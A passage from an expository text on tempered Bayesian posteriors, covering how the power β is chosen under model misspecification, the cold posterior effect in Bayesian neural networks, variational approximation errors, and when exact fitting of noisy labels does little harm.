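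Regression has a similar problem. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data in which the noise varied between inputs, but their model assumed constant noise. As the sample grew, the Bayesian posterior moved to ever more complex models. To remedy this, they use β below n and learn its value from the data with a method called SafeBayes. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, lists other ways to set β, such as matching the variability of a bootstrap (refitting on resampled data). He points out that a single number can't in general correct the uncertainty about every parameter.

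Such methods can choose β in unexpected ways. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) reports simulations of linear regression with up to 5,000 examples, including some where the model omitted a relevant variable. SafeBayes chose β/n close to a constant. When the variable was omitted, Bayesian cross-validation, which scores the predicted probability of each held-out example, chose β/n of order 1/n, so β hardly grew with n. Cross-validation can also choose β = ∞ in a fixed share of datasets.

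When n is large, predictions may barely depend on β/n. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues prove this in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024), even for wrong models, provided that the posterior has concentrated around one parameter value. In small samples, β can still matter. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, there is a 6.4% chance of seeing no heads in three tosses. The best-fitting parameter then gives heads probability zero, so any finite β would predict better.

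### The cold posterior effect

In experiments with neural networks, cooling seems to improve predictions. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) averaged the predictions of networks sampled from the Bayesian posterior. On CIFAR-10 images, the averaged predictions were worse than those of one network trained by ordinary gradient descent. Raising the posterior density to a power 1/T with T below 1 improved accuracy, and at T = 0.0001 the average beat the single network. On IMDB film reviews, the best T was between about 0.01 and 0.2. They named the improvement at T below 1 the *cold posterior effect*.

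In this notation β = n/T, so T = 0.0001 with 50,000 images gives β = 500 million. The prior is also raised to the power 1/T, so it narrows as β grows, as in the earlier case, and the limit is penalised ERM, not plain ERM. Researchers call the version with a fixed prior *tempering*.

Wenzel and colleagues found that cooling did not help on artificial data generated by networks drawn from the prior, where T = 1 was best. This suggests that something is wrong in the real setting, such as the likelihood, the prior or the sampling.

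One possible cause of the cold posterior effect is data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of each image, such as mirrored ones. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) attributes most of the effect to augmentation and finds that cold posteriors aren't needed for near-optimal performance. But Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, cite later work by Seth Nabarro and colleagues in which the effect remained even when the probability model treated augmentation properly.

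Another possible explanation is that the likelihood assumes too much label noise, because people who build image datasets filter and clean them. In the earlier noise model for the 0-1 loss, the right β is about 1.4n for 20% wrong labels and 4.6n for 1%. A β above n can therefore be correct when the labels are clean.

A poor prior could also cause the effect. Cheng and colleagues report that Vincent Fortuin and others weakened it with priors that make very large weights more likely. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) adds that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only when the Bayesian posterior underfits. In that case, β = n would be to the left of the lowest population risk in this section's first table.

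In *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes*, Pitas and Arbel use PAC-Bayes bounds to account for the cold posterior effect. These bounds guarantee good predictions on new data from a limited number of examples, which Bayes' rule does not, and their temperature need not equal 1. They report that the bounds capture important aspects of the effect when they approximate the posterior with a Gaussian fitted around one trained network.

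### Errors from approximating the posterior

Cooling can also correct an error from approximating the posterior. A common method approximates it with an independent bell curve for each weight. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves for linear regression that this method makes predictions too uncertain, on average, for inputs like the training data, even when the model and the prior are correct.

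Suppose a model has two weights with prior variance 1, the noise variance is 1, and there are ten examples at x = (1, 1). The prediction at (1, 1) has variance 2/21 ≈ 0.095 under the exact posterior, but 2/11 ≈ 0.18 under the approximation. Cooling to T = 11/21 ≈ 0.52 makes the two equal. At (1, −1), a direction the data give no information about, the exact variance is 2 and the approximation's variance is already far too small, so cooling makes the prediction worse.

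In November 2026 Cheng and colleagues compared approximation methods on three image datasets, using four kinds of prior, temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷ and no data augmentation. The kind of prior made little difference. Methods that use independent bell curves showed a strong cold posterior effect and had the weakest results even at their best temperatures. Methods that train several networks together and push them apart showed a much weaker effect, and often matched or beat ordinary training. The comparison used fixed prior settings and a small tuning budget, but it shows that the effect can appear without augmentation and that its size depends strongly on the approximation method.

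### When exact fitting does little harm

If some rule with positive prior probability makes no mistakes on new data, there is no noise to fit. Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, study a learner that returns the shortest computer program fitting the training data exactly. If a perfect program has length ℓ, the learner needs on the order of ℓ/ε examples to reach an expected error of ε.

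With noisy labels, a program can fit the data exactly by stating a good rule and listing its exceptions, which takes about nH(L*) bits. The shortest program that fits exactly is at most this long, so its limiting error is at most 1 − 2^(−H(L*)). This bound is 0.39 for 20% noise and 0.054 for 1% noise. With an unfavourable prior, exact fitting can lead to an error close to 1 at either noise level.

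The harm also depends on how a rule that fits the training data exactly predicts on new inputs. Suppose that 20 of 100 labels are wrong and that inputs never repeat. A rule that matches the true rule except at those 20 inputs makes no training errors and gets 20% of new labels wrong, as the true rule does. One of the random tables from earlier also fits perfectly but gets 50% wrong. In the limit β → ∞, the prior alone determines which of these two kinds of rule the learner is likely to draw. Zhu and Srebro note that many specific priors are known to keep the harm moderate, or avoid it, even at λ = 0.
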